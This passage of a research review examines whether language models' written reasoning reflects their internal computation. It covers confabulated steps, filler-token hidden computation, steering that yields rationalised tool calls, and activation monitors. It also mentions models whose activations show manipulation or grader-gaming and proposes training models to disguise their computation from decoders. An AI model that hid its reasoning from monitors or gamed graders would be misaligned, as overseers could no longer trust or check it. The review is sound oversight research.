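| Numbers altered | Answer unchanged, alterations before the boundary | Answer unchanged, alterations after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The test is somewhat biased toward finding this contrast. When the earlier text was altered, everything after the boundary was deleted, so the model had no chance to notice and repair the damage. When the later text was altered, the earlier text stayed intact. Even so, altering half of the later numbers changed 28% of answers. The later text may therefore add nothing the model needs, but the model still reads it, and a mistake there can mislead it.

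### A step-level count

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (May 2026) tried to measure the step-by-step mismatch between a model's internal commitment to an answer and its written reasoning. They tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven reasoning benchmarks. At the end of each step, they used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer from the activations, and counted the model as committed if that probability exceeded 0.3. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text yet. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps.

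Li and colleagues sorted about 168,000 mismatches into overlapping types. In 58.0% of them, the probability of the answer hardly changed from one step to the next. They call these confabulated steps and interpret them as reasoning that continues after the model has settled on an answer.

The number doesn't quite support that interpretation. A step counts as confabulated if the activations and the text disagree and the probability changes by less than 0.02, but the probability doesn't have to be high. If the text mentions the right option while listing all of them, and the lens gives that option a steady 0.05, the step counts even though the model hasn't settled on an answer. About 85% of the confabulated steps are in traces where the model did not commit to an answer at least two steps before the text gave it. On MMLU-Pro, a harder variant of MMLU, the share is 99.4%. Li and colleagues take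 this as a sign that confabulation is separate from early commitment, but it may equally mean that many of these steps don't follow a commitment at all.

In a closer check of 1,704 such steps, the answer never changed and its average probability was 0.85, which does fit their account. But these steps are less than 2% of the total, so we can't take the 58% as the share of mismatches that come after the answer is settled.

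### Decisions before the first word

Some of a model's choices may be detectable in its activations before it starts reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (April 2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues trained a simple probe to predict whether a model would call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. The probe used activations from just before the first reasoning token, in Qwen3 4B and GLM-Z1 9B, on two benchmarks. Its AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The AUROC dropped early in the reasoning and recovered by the end.

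A probe can predict the decision well even if the model hasn't made it yet. In some prompts no tool is available, and in others none fits the request. The probe could pick up on this and use it to predict the decision, just as a person could by reading the prompt.

Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore also changed the activations. They computed the average difference in activations between cases with and without a tool call, then added or subtracted it. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether they added or subtracted the difference. A vector taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

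The reasoning was often a rationalization of the new decision. Asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3 4B normally explained that it could not. After the change, its reasoning led to setting the volume to 100. On one benchmark, two language models judged Qwen3 4B's reasoning for decisions that had flipped to a tool call. They agreed on a label for 58 of these decisions, and in 53 of the 58 they found that the reasoning contained invented facts, default values or user wishes.

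This is good evidence that a chain of thought can justify a choice without mentioning what caused it. It is weaker evidence that the model chooses before it reasons, because the researchers kept altering the activations during the reasoning, which could have influenced the choice at any point.

### Reading a decision or the next word

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, November 2026) raises a difficulty that applies to all of the probe results. A model that weighs several candidates in its reasoning has to name them, and just before it writes a name, its activations must contain whatever it needs to write that name. If a probe finds "B" there, the model may have chosen B, or it may only be about to mention it.

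Han and colleagues separated these by looking at places where they differ. They gave Qwen3.5 4B puzzles with several candidate answers and took the activations one token before the model first named a wrong candidate, in traces where it had not yet named the right one. They then trained one probe to predict the candidate about to be named and another of the same kind to predict the final answer.

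| Accuracy just before a wrong candidate | Coming name | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | .966 (chance .234) | .221 (chance .186) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .867 (chance .244) | .240 (chance .192) |

The probe could barely read the model's final answer at these positions. The answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. For Qwen3.5 4B, the probe's accuracy was .182 sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion and .857 one token before.

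In an exploratory test, they replaced the activations before one candidate's name with those from before another's. The model then wrote the other name in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when nothing was replaced. The information that the probe reads so well at these positions thus seems to have little influence on the final answer, though they did not decide in advance how small an effect would count as no effect.

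Han and colleagues also report a case with the opposite result. They gave Qwen3 8B questions from MMLU and used a probe over the whole preceding text, like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. At positions where the next option to be mentioned was not the final answer, the probe for the final answer beat a fixed guess by 62.8 percentage points, while the probe for the next mention beat a fixed guess by only 23.0. The probe could read the final answer even before any option letter had appeared. It was tracking the model's own answer rather than the correct one. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, it gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time.

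The two experiments differed in model, task, positions and probe. Han and colleagues attempted a matched comparison, but some of the probes failed to train, so nobody yet knows what reverses the result.

The challenge affects some claims about early commitment more than others, and the main finding about MMLU holds up well. In the counterexample, a similar probe on similar questions also detects the final answer early. Forced answers from DeepSeek-R1 show the same gap as the probe, without relying on a probe that might have learned to read the next word.

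The logit lens is more likely to miss an inference because it translates activations into the tokens they most resemble. In one example from Li and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 14B used a standard inequality to derive a minimum of 16, but the lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00 at that step. The probability rose to 1.00 at the next step, where the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16." The lens seems to have detected the model writing the number but not inferring it.

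Even when a probe correctly reads an answer from a model partway through its reasoning, this shows only that the answer is available, and the model can still change it. In *Reasoning Theater*, DeepSeek-R1 had to predict what a line of Python 3 code would print. The probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer had reached 90% before the model identified the difference between the versions at step 38 and corrected its answer. Stopping the reasoning at 90% would have produced the wrong answer. It is therefore safer to conclude that the model could already give an answer than that it had already decided on one.

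### Why forced answers can miss text used as filler

A model that uses its text as filler has not settled on an answer at the start, so a search for early commitment will find none. If the model is forced to answer partway through, it draws on its activations as well as the words. The answer's probability should therefore rise as the model writes, just as accuracy rose with more dots in the tests by Brauer and colleagues.

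Comparing forced answers with a text monitor's guesses can reveal hidden computation in some cases. If a model writes about light bulbs while the probability of 80, its answer to a sum, climbs, the text gives the monitor no information about the sum, and the forced answers improve faster than the monitor's guesses. But suppose a model compares a dozen candidates in parallel and, as one begins to win, writes a persuasive argument for it that played no part in the comparison. The monitor's guesses, based on that argument, then improve at about the same rate as the forced answers. The difference in rates is close to zero, which Boppana and colleagues would classify as genuine reasoning.

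The figure of about 0.01 for DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA-Diamond has the same limit. It is good evidence that the model did not have its answers in advance, but it doesn't show that the written arguments produced them.

Telling these apart requires a change to the words that leaves their positions in place, together with a deletion that removes both.

| Role of the text | Replace it with other text of the same length | Delete it |
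|---|---|---|
| Redundant | No effect | No effect |
| Filler | No effect | Answer gets worse |
| Real content | Answer gets worse | Answer gets worse, unless the model can work the step out again |

The replacement works on the same principle as comparing written reasoning with filler of equal length. It has a similar weakness because replacement text can distract or mislead a model.

The altered numbers in the AIME problems are a replacement of this kind. They leave the number of positions almost unchanged, so if the model needed only the positions, its answers should have stayed mostly the same. But altering a fifth of the numbers before the boundary changed the answer in 39% of cases. GPT-OSS 20B clearly uses the content of what it writes when it does hard mathematics. The text in those traces is therefore not purely filler, but the model might also do other computation at the same positions.

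Li and colleagues come closest to running both tests. In 1,733 traces, they replaced a confabulated step with text of the same length from another problem. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero, while replacing a nearby or random step lowered it by about two points. The words in the confabulated steps therefore had almost no effect on accuracy. This result alone doesn't show whether those steps were redundant or served as filler.

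Their deletion test should distinguish between the two. When they cut the reasoning off at a confabulated step and made the model answer, accuracy was 2.8 points higher than when they cut at a neighbouring step and 7.8 points higher than when they cut at a random one. If the model had needed the positions that followed, cutting there should have lowered accuracy. However, they compared the cuts only with each other, not with the full text, so the test would miss a loss common to all of them. The advantage over a neighbouring step also appeared only on tasks with simple answers, such as logic puzzles and MMLU-Pro. It disappeared on competition mathematics and GPQA-Diamond, where Li and colleagues think the model may still have been computing when it was cut off.

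Redundant text is therefore the more likely explanation on the easier tasks, but the evidence doesn't distinguish filler from real content on the harder ones, where a model would have the most use for extra computation. Replacing a single step is also a weak test in both cases, because a computation spread over hundreds of positions could still work after losing a few.

### What models can do with words as filler

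The most direct experiment would place reasoning about one question between a different question and its answer, and measure the uplift. Baherwani and colleagues say they did not test natural reasoning text as filler. Using words as filler does not seem to be a problem in itself, since on some tasks word lists helped Claude Opus 4.5 as much as numbers did.

A model also seems to keep the benefit when it produces the filler itself. When Opus 4.5 repeatedly wrote "pause" before answering, it got 82.0% of the multiplications right, compared with 80.7% when the researchers supplied the same words. But nobody has measured how much spare capacity a model has while writing an argument instead of repeating a word.

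Models seem to have little capacity for side work even while producing plain filler. Baherwani and colleagues told Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to reply "N/A" if the product met a hidden condition. When the condition was that the product is odd, counting to 100 before answering raised the share of odd products the model caught from 33.5% to 44.5%. For two conditions that took more arithmetic, the gains were within the noise, and the model caught about 1% of cases under the hardest condition.

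### Attempts to train it

Baherwani and colleagues also tried to train a model to do hidden work while writing readable text. They gave Qwen3 235B two grade-school math problems in one prompt and had it write reasoning about each. They trained it using reinforcement learning with several objectives and looked for any sign that it had learned to work on the second problem while writing about the first.

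They found none; the model learned easier ways to score well instead. When they deleted the text about the first problem or replaced it with random tokens, the answer to the second never depended on what that text contained. Under one objective, deleting it did lower accuracy on the second problem from 96.5% to 94.4%, but putting a single random token in its place restored the full score. Accuracy apparently depended on something being there. One token leaves far too little room for the computation, so this result counts against filler as well as against a hidden message.

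Training on meaningless filler also brought no lasting benefit. After reinforcement learning, the model answered 73.2% of 10,000 multiplication problems correctly without filler, 73.6% after random numbers the researchers supplied, and 73.3% after random numbers it wrote itself. None of the differences is significant.

During finetuning, the model learned to imitate filler written by Opus 4.5, but it did equally well without it. Baherwani and colleagues find this unsurprising, because whatever makes filler useful to Opus 4.5 happens in its activations, and another model can't copy that from a list of numbers.

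These negative results come from one model, which made little use of filler to begin with. DeepSeek V3 and Opus 4.5 might respond differently to the same training. The paired problems were also easy, and a model that solves nearly all of them with visible reasoning has little to gain from hidden computation on one of them.

The training method also matters, so a failure under one method is little evidence about what another could achieve. Pfau and colleagues' small models learned to use dots only when their training data included suitable written solutions. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains a model to reason in abstract tokens that people cannot read, on the premise that the model can learn to store and carry information in a few extra positions.

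Neither of those successes involved readable text, though. Readable text is harder to use as filler than dots or invented symbols, because it has to make sense to a reader while the model does unrelated work. The experiments with Qwen3 235B are evidence against a model learning to do this from ordinary training for correct answers. They don't rule it out for a more capable model, and no published experiment has tried the same training on a model that already uses filler well.

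## Can activations reveal what the tokens do not?

Brauer and colleagues argue that an auditor who can read a model's activations may be able to detect computation that is missing from its output. They claim only that hidden computation over filler is at least partly readable, on tasks that split cleanly into steps. On this view, the blind spot is specific to monitoring visible tokens. A row of dots is a good test of the idea, because anything an auditor learns about the question from those positions must come from the activations.

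### The logit lens

The logit lens takes the vector $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer $\ell$ and converts it into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer, by rescaling it and multiplying it by the model's fixed output matrix, $W_U$:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\bigr)$$

If a model has recalled 74 by layer 50 at some dot, "74" may rank near the top of that layer's list, even though the model actually predicts another dot there.

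The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two weaknesses of the lens. The method assumes that middle layers store information in the same format the last layer uses, which they may not. It also shows only what someone could recover from an activation, and the model may not use that information.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) gives an example of a readout missing a number the model was about to write. The model was writing out an addition, "8+1 (carry) = 9". Just before it wrote the carried 1, the top five tokens at layer 23 were all variants of "carry", and "1" ranked 82nd. Just before it wrote the result, "9" had a probability of 0.848. So a number missing from the top of the list may still appear later, or may be present in a form the lens cannot translate.

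Bharadwaj had already tried the lens on a small transformer trained to use dots. Brauer and colleagues applied it to large models without that training, and developed a method that doesn't require knowing the answer.

### From activations to a guess

The method has four stages. It starts by running the model and saving the activations at every layer and every filler position.

It then applies the lens to each saved vector from layer 30 upward, where the readings are more reliable. Many tokens score highly whatever the question, because they reflect the format of the prompt. To remove them, the method subtracts each token's average probability at the same layer and position across all the questions. Suppose the lens gives "74" a probability of 0.30 at one dot after the tungsten question and 0.01 on average. It keeps a score of 0.29. If "Answer" gets 0.40 after every question, its score is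 zero. (These numbers are invented.)

The third stage pools the scores. For question $e$ and token $v$, the total is

$$R_e(v) = \sum_{\ell,\,t}\bigl(p_e(v \mid \ell, t) - \bar p(v \mid \ell, t)\bigr)$$

where $t$ runs over the filler positions, $\bar p$ is the average across questions, and each layer and position contributes only its 30 highest-scoring tokens. A token that appears weakly at many dots can therefore rank as high as one that appears strongly at a single dot. The method keeps the 50 tokens with the highest totals.

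Finally, a language model, either Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives the 50 tokens with their scores and guesses what the first model was working on. This judge doesn't see the question or the answer, but its prompt does give it some information. For the sums, it is told that the tokens come from a model's internal state during a calculation and is asked which two numbers the model was thinking about.

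One list in Brauer and colleagues' paper begins with the Chinese word for boron, followed by "Neptune", "filler", "93", a Chinese phrase for "number five", "5", "Np" and "Californ". Boron is element 5 and neptunium, whose symbol is Np, is element 93, so it is easy to infer that the question asks for the sum of their atomic numbers. The sum is 98, the atomic number of californium, but californium may be on the list only because it is close to neptunium in the periodic table.

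No stage needs labels or training, but subtracting the average requires many runs with the same layout, so an auditor with a single suspicious transcript could not do it. On sums with ten dots, skipping the subtraction lowered Sonnet's success rate from 82.4% to 73.8%. When the filler was counting, skipping it sometimes helped, because the average contains numbers that may also be part of the calculation.

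### One sum, from question to answer

Brauer and colleagues mapped where each value appears by using the true values, which an auditor would not have. For DeepSeek V3's sums of two atomic numbers with ten filler dots, they checked how often the top-ranked number at each layer and position matched the true value. The table shows the layer and position with the most matches for each value, across the 244 of 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly.

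| Value | Tungsten example | Where the lens read it best | Top number in |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 74 | The label "Filler:", layer 50 | 78.7% |
| Second number | 6 | A dot, layer 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | 80 | The answer position, layer 59 | 88.5% |

In the tungsten example, 74 would typically appear at the start of the filler, 6 further along, and 80 in the last layers just before the answer. The label "Filler:" is an ordinary word, but it is the same for every question, so a reader learns no more from it than from a dot. Kimi K2 showed the same general pattern, and so did DeepSeek V3 when the filler was counting or 50 dots.

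The first two rows are better evidence of hidden computation than the third, because just before the answer the lens may only be reading the word the model is about to write. This confound also affects probes on readable reasoning, but it can't explain why the lens reads 74 at a position where the next token is a dot. The cache transplants add causal evidence that the positions where the lens finds a number are the ones that affect the answer.

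On the equations task, Brauer and colleagues compared filler with written reasoning, using 500 examples of each. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps, each value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it. With 25 filler dots, the values were spread across the dots, and later steps of the calculation appeared in later layers. The steps follow the same layer order when the model answers immediately, in a single pass at the answer position. The comparison is visual and covers only one task, but it fits the architectural argument that filler adds width, not depth.

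### Where a failed sum goes wrong

The activations can also show where a calculation went wrong. The figures below, from the pooled lists for the same ten-dot sums, give the share of questions in which each value was among the two highest-scoring numbers.

| | DeepSeek V3, right | DeepSeek V3, wrong | Kimi K2, right | Kimi K2, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both numbers to be added | 34.0% | 55.4% | 72.4% | 81.8% |
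| Their sum | 21.7% | 2.0% | 11.2% | 0.7% |

In the failed cases, the models had usually recalled the two numbers but had not formed the correct sum. The two numbers were even easier to find than in the successful cases, because the sum did not displace them from the top places. Part of this contrast is true almost by definition, since a model about to give a wrong answer is unlikely to represent the right one. It may have formed a different sum. But the presence of both numbers suggests that recall wasn't the problem.

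DeepSeek V3 failed differently on questions about capital cities. The name of the capital appeared in 58% of its successful cases and 48% of its failures, so in some failures the model had probably never recalled the city. Forced answers couldn't distinguish these two kinds of failure, because both end in a low probability for the right answer.

### How much the method recovers

The next table covers only questions the models answered correctly. Without a judge, success means that the hidden value was among the two highest-scoring tokens of the right kind. For sums of two facts, both numbers had to be the top two tokens of that kind. With a judge, success means that the hidden value was among the judge's first two guesses.

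| Task and model | No judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| Sum of two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 51.1% | 82.3% |
| Sum of two facts, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Letter position, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter position, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 83.9% | 90.2% |
| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

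The range is therefore 35% to 85% without a judge and 82% to 94% with the better judge. The judge almost never succeeded when given the list from a different question, so it was not just guessing from the type of task.

The judge added most on DeepSeek V3's sums of two facts, and Brauer and colleagues ran two further controls to find out why.

| What Sonnet saw, sums of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
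|---|---|---|
| The full list | 82.3% | 90.0% |
| Only the numbers | 36.4% | 73.1% |
| The full list, with the two true numbers replaced by random ones | 39.2% | 28.2% |

When given only the numbers, the judge did no better than picking the top two. It needs words such as "boron" to tell the numbers being added from the sum and from near misses. It did much worse when the true numbers were replaced, so it also relies on finding them in the list. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge chooses among candidates rather than generating them. This is slightly overstated for DeepSeek V3, because the judge still named both numbers in 39.2% of cases where they were missing, and must have worked them out from the names of the elements.

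Those names are in the question, which an auditor normally has, so the auditor can look up boron without access to activations. The judged figure for these sums therefore mixes what the model computed with what it copied from the prompt. The figure without a judge is stricter, but too strict in one way, because in the cases it counts as failures, the first number was still somewhere in DeepSeek V3's list 92.5% of the time and the second 77.0% of the time.

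The equations give the cleanest result. Their variable names are nonsense, so context cannot help, and the judge added almost nothing. In the earlier example, which starts from bec = 50, the method looks for the middle value, cad = 79, which is not in the prompt. Across the equations, the middle value was among the top two numbers in 82% of cases, but the starting value, which is in the prompt, was among them in only 2%. The method therefore mostly recovers values the model computed. When the middle value wasn't the top number, the top number was usually the next value in the calculation.

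The results also don't depend much on technical choices. Brauer and colleagues used compressed copies of the models, but DeepSeek V3 at its original precision gave similar figures for the two-fact sums.

### Goals and plans

Atomic numbers and cities are easy cases. Brauer and colleagues chose tasks with a hidden value that a word or number can name, and their tests gave the models no incentive to hide it. They limit their claims to these conditions. The lens can't show computation in attention patterns or in activation directions that don't correspond to any token. An intention to deceive has no single token, although related words might reveal it.

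There is some evidence that they do. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, refined the logit lens so that it no longer assumes that all layers share one format. Their Jacobian lens first multiplies the activation by a matrix:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

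The matrix describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the last layer at that position and later ones ($t' \ge t$), averaged over a thousand prompts. The top tokens are those that the activation tends to make the model output, either at that position or later.

In safety tests of Anthropic's models, this lens showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" when the output did not state such thoughts. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" when a model seemed to recognise a test, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. A monitor would most want to find this kind of content. But an auditor who sees "secretly" still doesn't know what the secret is, and the researchers knew what to look for in the model trained to write malicious code. The standard lens also covers only concepts that fit in one token. On DeepSeek V3's sums, it found the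 hidden values at the same layers and positions as the logit lens, with accuracies within two points.

Natural language autoencoders, introduced by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, produce whole sentences instead. One model describes an activation in words, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards both when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used such descriptions to find cases where Claude Opus 4.8 seemed to reason about a grader during training, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading.

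A description can help to rebuild an activation and still contain false claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured this with a model that scored competing descriptions. The true description of an activation scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than fluent descriptions of the same activation with one to four claims falsified only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%.

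Bazzani and Mossing also ran a test similar to the filler experiments. They had Qwen3 8B answer mathematics problems immediately and checked whether a description of its last activation before the answer mentioned a plausible technique. Scores rose over the first 100 rounds of training and then declined, even as the copies of the activations kept improving. Even when a description mentioned a plausible technique, the model may have used a different one.

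Their results on misleading hints are more discouraging for faithfulness. They tested whether a description could reveal that a hint had caused a wrong answer, and neither longer training nor any of their improvements to the method raised the score. Whether a hint caused an answer depends on what the model would have done without it, and they suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under a different prompt.

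### Probes for unfaithfulness

Another approach is to skip the content and train a classifier to detect unfaithful reasoning directly. Angdembay and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using the expert-labelled benchmark traces. They ran each finished trace through the model again, took the activations at the final position, and trained a linear probe to separate faithful from unfaithful traces. Because correctness distorts the token-level signals, they trained separate probes for right and wrong answers.

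| AUROC at the best layer | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.62 (not significant) |
| Right answers | 0.76 (not significant) | 0.70 |

The probe for Llama's wrong answers is the most interesting because every signal based on probabilities was close to chance on those answers. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results inflates a probe's score, but this probe still scored 0.67 when the layer was chosen using only the training data. Its scores were almost unrelated to the prompted judge's, and combining the two worked slightly better than using the judge alone. The activations therefore seem to contain some evidence that neither the probabilities nor the judge's reading of the text captured.

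Each probe detected unfaithfulness only in the kind of answer it was trained on. When Angdembay and colleagues trained a probe on wrong answers and tested it on right ones, or the reverse, the average AUROC across layers was between 0.52 and 0.57, which they could not distinguish from chance. They found no direction in the activations that marks unfaithfulness in both cases. The samples were small (Llama had only 26 unfaithful traces with right answers), so a shared direction may still exist. For now, it isn't safe to assume that a probe trained on one kind of unfaithful reasoning will detect another.

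The choice of training data is also a problem for probes. The easiest way to get many unfaithful traces is to give a model the answer and tell it to write a justification. Probes detected such traces in all seven models tested, but failed on the traces that experts had labelled unfaithful. Probes trained on answers changed by a hint did transfer to Llama's wrong answers, with an average AUROC of 0.62. A developer who tested a probe only on instructed justifications would be far too confident in it.

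These probes used activations from ordinary prose rather than filler. Baherwani and colleagues trained probes on filler in Qwen3 235B, using a task in which the model counts variables in code. Using activations averaged over the filler, a probe predicted the right count 70% of the time when the filler was animal names and 55% when it was Fibonacci numbers, compared with 56% without filler and 20% by chance. Activations at a single position gave the probe no useful information. They suggest that monitoring activations could detect computation that monitoring tokens would miss. But this probe learned to predict the answer to one kind of question, not to recognise that hidden reasoning is happening.

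### Access and cost

| Method | What it requires | What it can show over a row of dots |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Output probabilities | Almost nothing |
| Forced answers | Re-running the model | That the answer became likelier |
| Linear probe | Activations and labelled examples | The one property it learned to detect |
| Lens and pooling | Activations and many similar runs | Candidate words and numbers |
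| Natural language autoencoder | Activations and two further trained models | A description, which may be false |

Token entropy takes almost no resources to compute, whereas Brauer and colleagues needed three or four Nvidia H200 chips to run the models. They stored about 50 megabytes of activations per question, about a terabyte in total, and made roughly 10,000 calls to the judges for each task.

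Some of this reflects the needs of research, since a monitor could apply the lens while the model runs and discard the activations. But converting 31 layers of DeepSeek V3 into scores for 129,000 tokens takes about three-quarters as much arithmetic as the model's own pass. That is practical for an audit of selected transcripts but a heavy computational load for all of a company's traffic. A trained linear probe takes far less computation because it needs only one small calculation for each activation it reads.

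Autoencoders take more compute, because a language model has to write a text for each activation. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to explain fewer positions. On three of four datasets about prompt injection and concealment, explaining 5% of the positions was nearly as likely to reveal the threat as explaining all of them. The structure of the chat was usually the best guide to which positions to explain, but it offers little help within a row of identical dots. An auditor who explained 5% of a 53-position filler would look at two or three positions and could easily miss one of the two numbers.

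Access limits these methods more than cost does. For closed models such as Claude Opus 4.5, only the developer and evaluators with white-box access can use them. Other outsiders can measure the uplift but can't find out what the model computed.

### What would show that it generalizes

The existing tests checked whether a method could find a value that the experimenters knew was there. A monitor has to find content that nobody has specified in advance and recognise when there is nothing to find. Every list the judges saw came from a question with a hidden value, so the tests don't show how often the method would raise a false alarm.

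A better test would start with several copies of an open model that already benefits from filler. One team would train some copies to follow a secret rule, such as giving a wrong answer whenever a product is odd, and to work out during the filler tokens whether the rule applies. It would train the other copies on the same problems without a rule. A second team, given the activations but not told the rule, would try to identify which copies follow one and what it is. A third team would try the same with only the text and the output probabilities. If the second team did clearly better than the third with few false alarms, and if removing the information it had decoded from the activations stopped the copies from following the rule, reading activations would have passed a realistic test.

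The first team would then retrain the copies, penalising them whenever the decoder found the rule. This would test whether a decoder could still read a model trained to spread out or disguise its computation, a question Brauer and colleagues leave open. If it could, and if the result held for rules that no single word describes, that would be good reason to expect the method to work outside the laboratory. If the decoder failed only after this retraining, activation reading would still be useful for models that have not learned to evade it, and developers would have a strong reason not to train against their own decoders.
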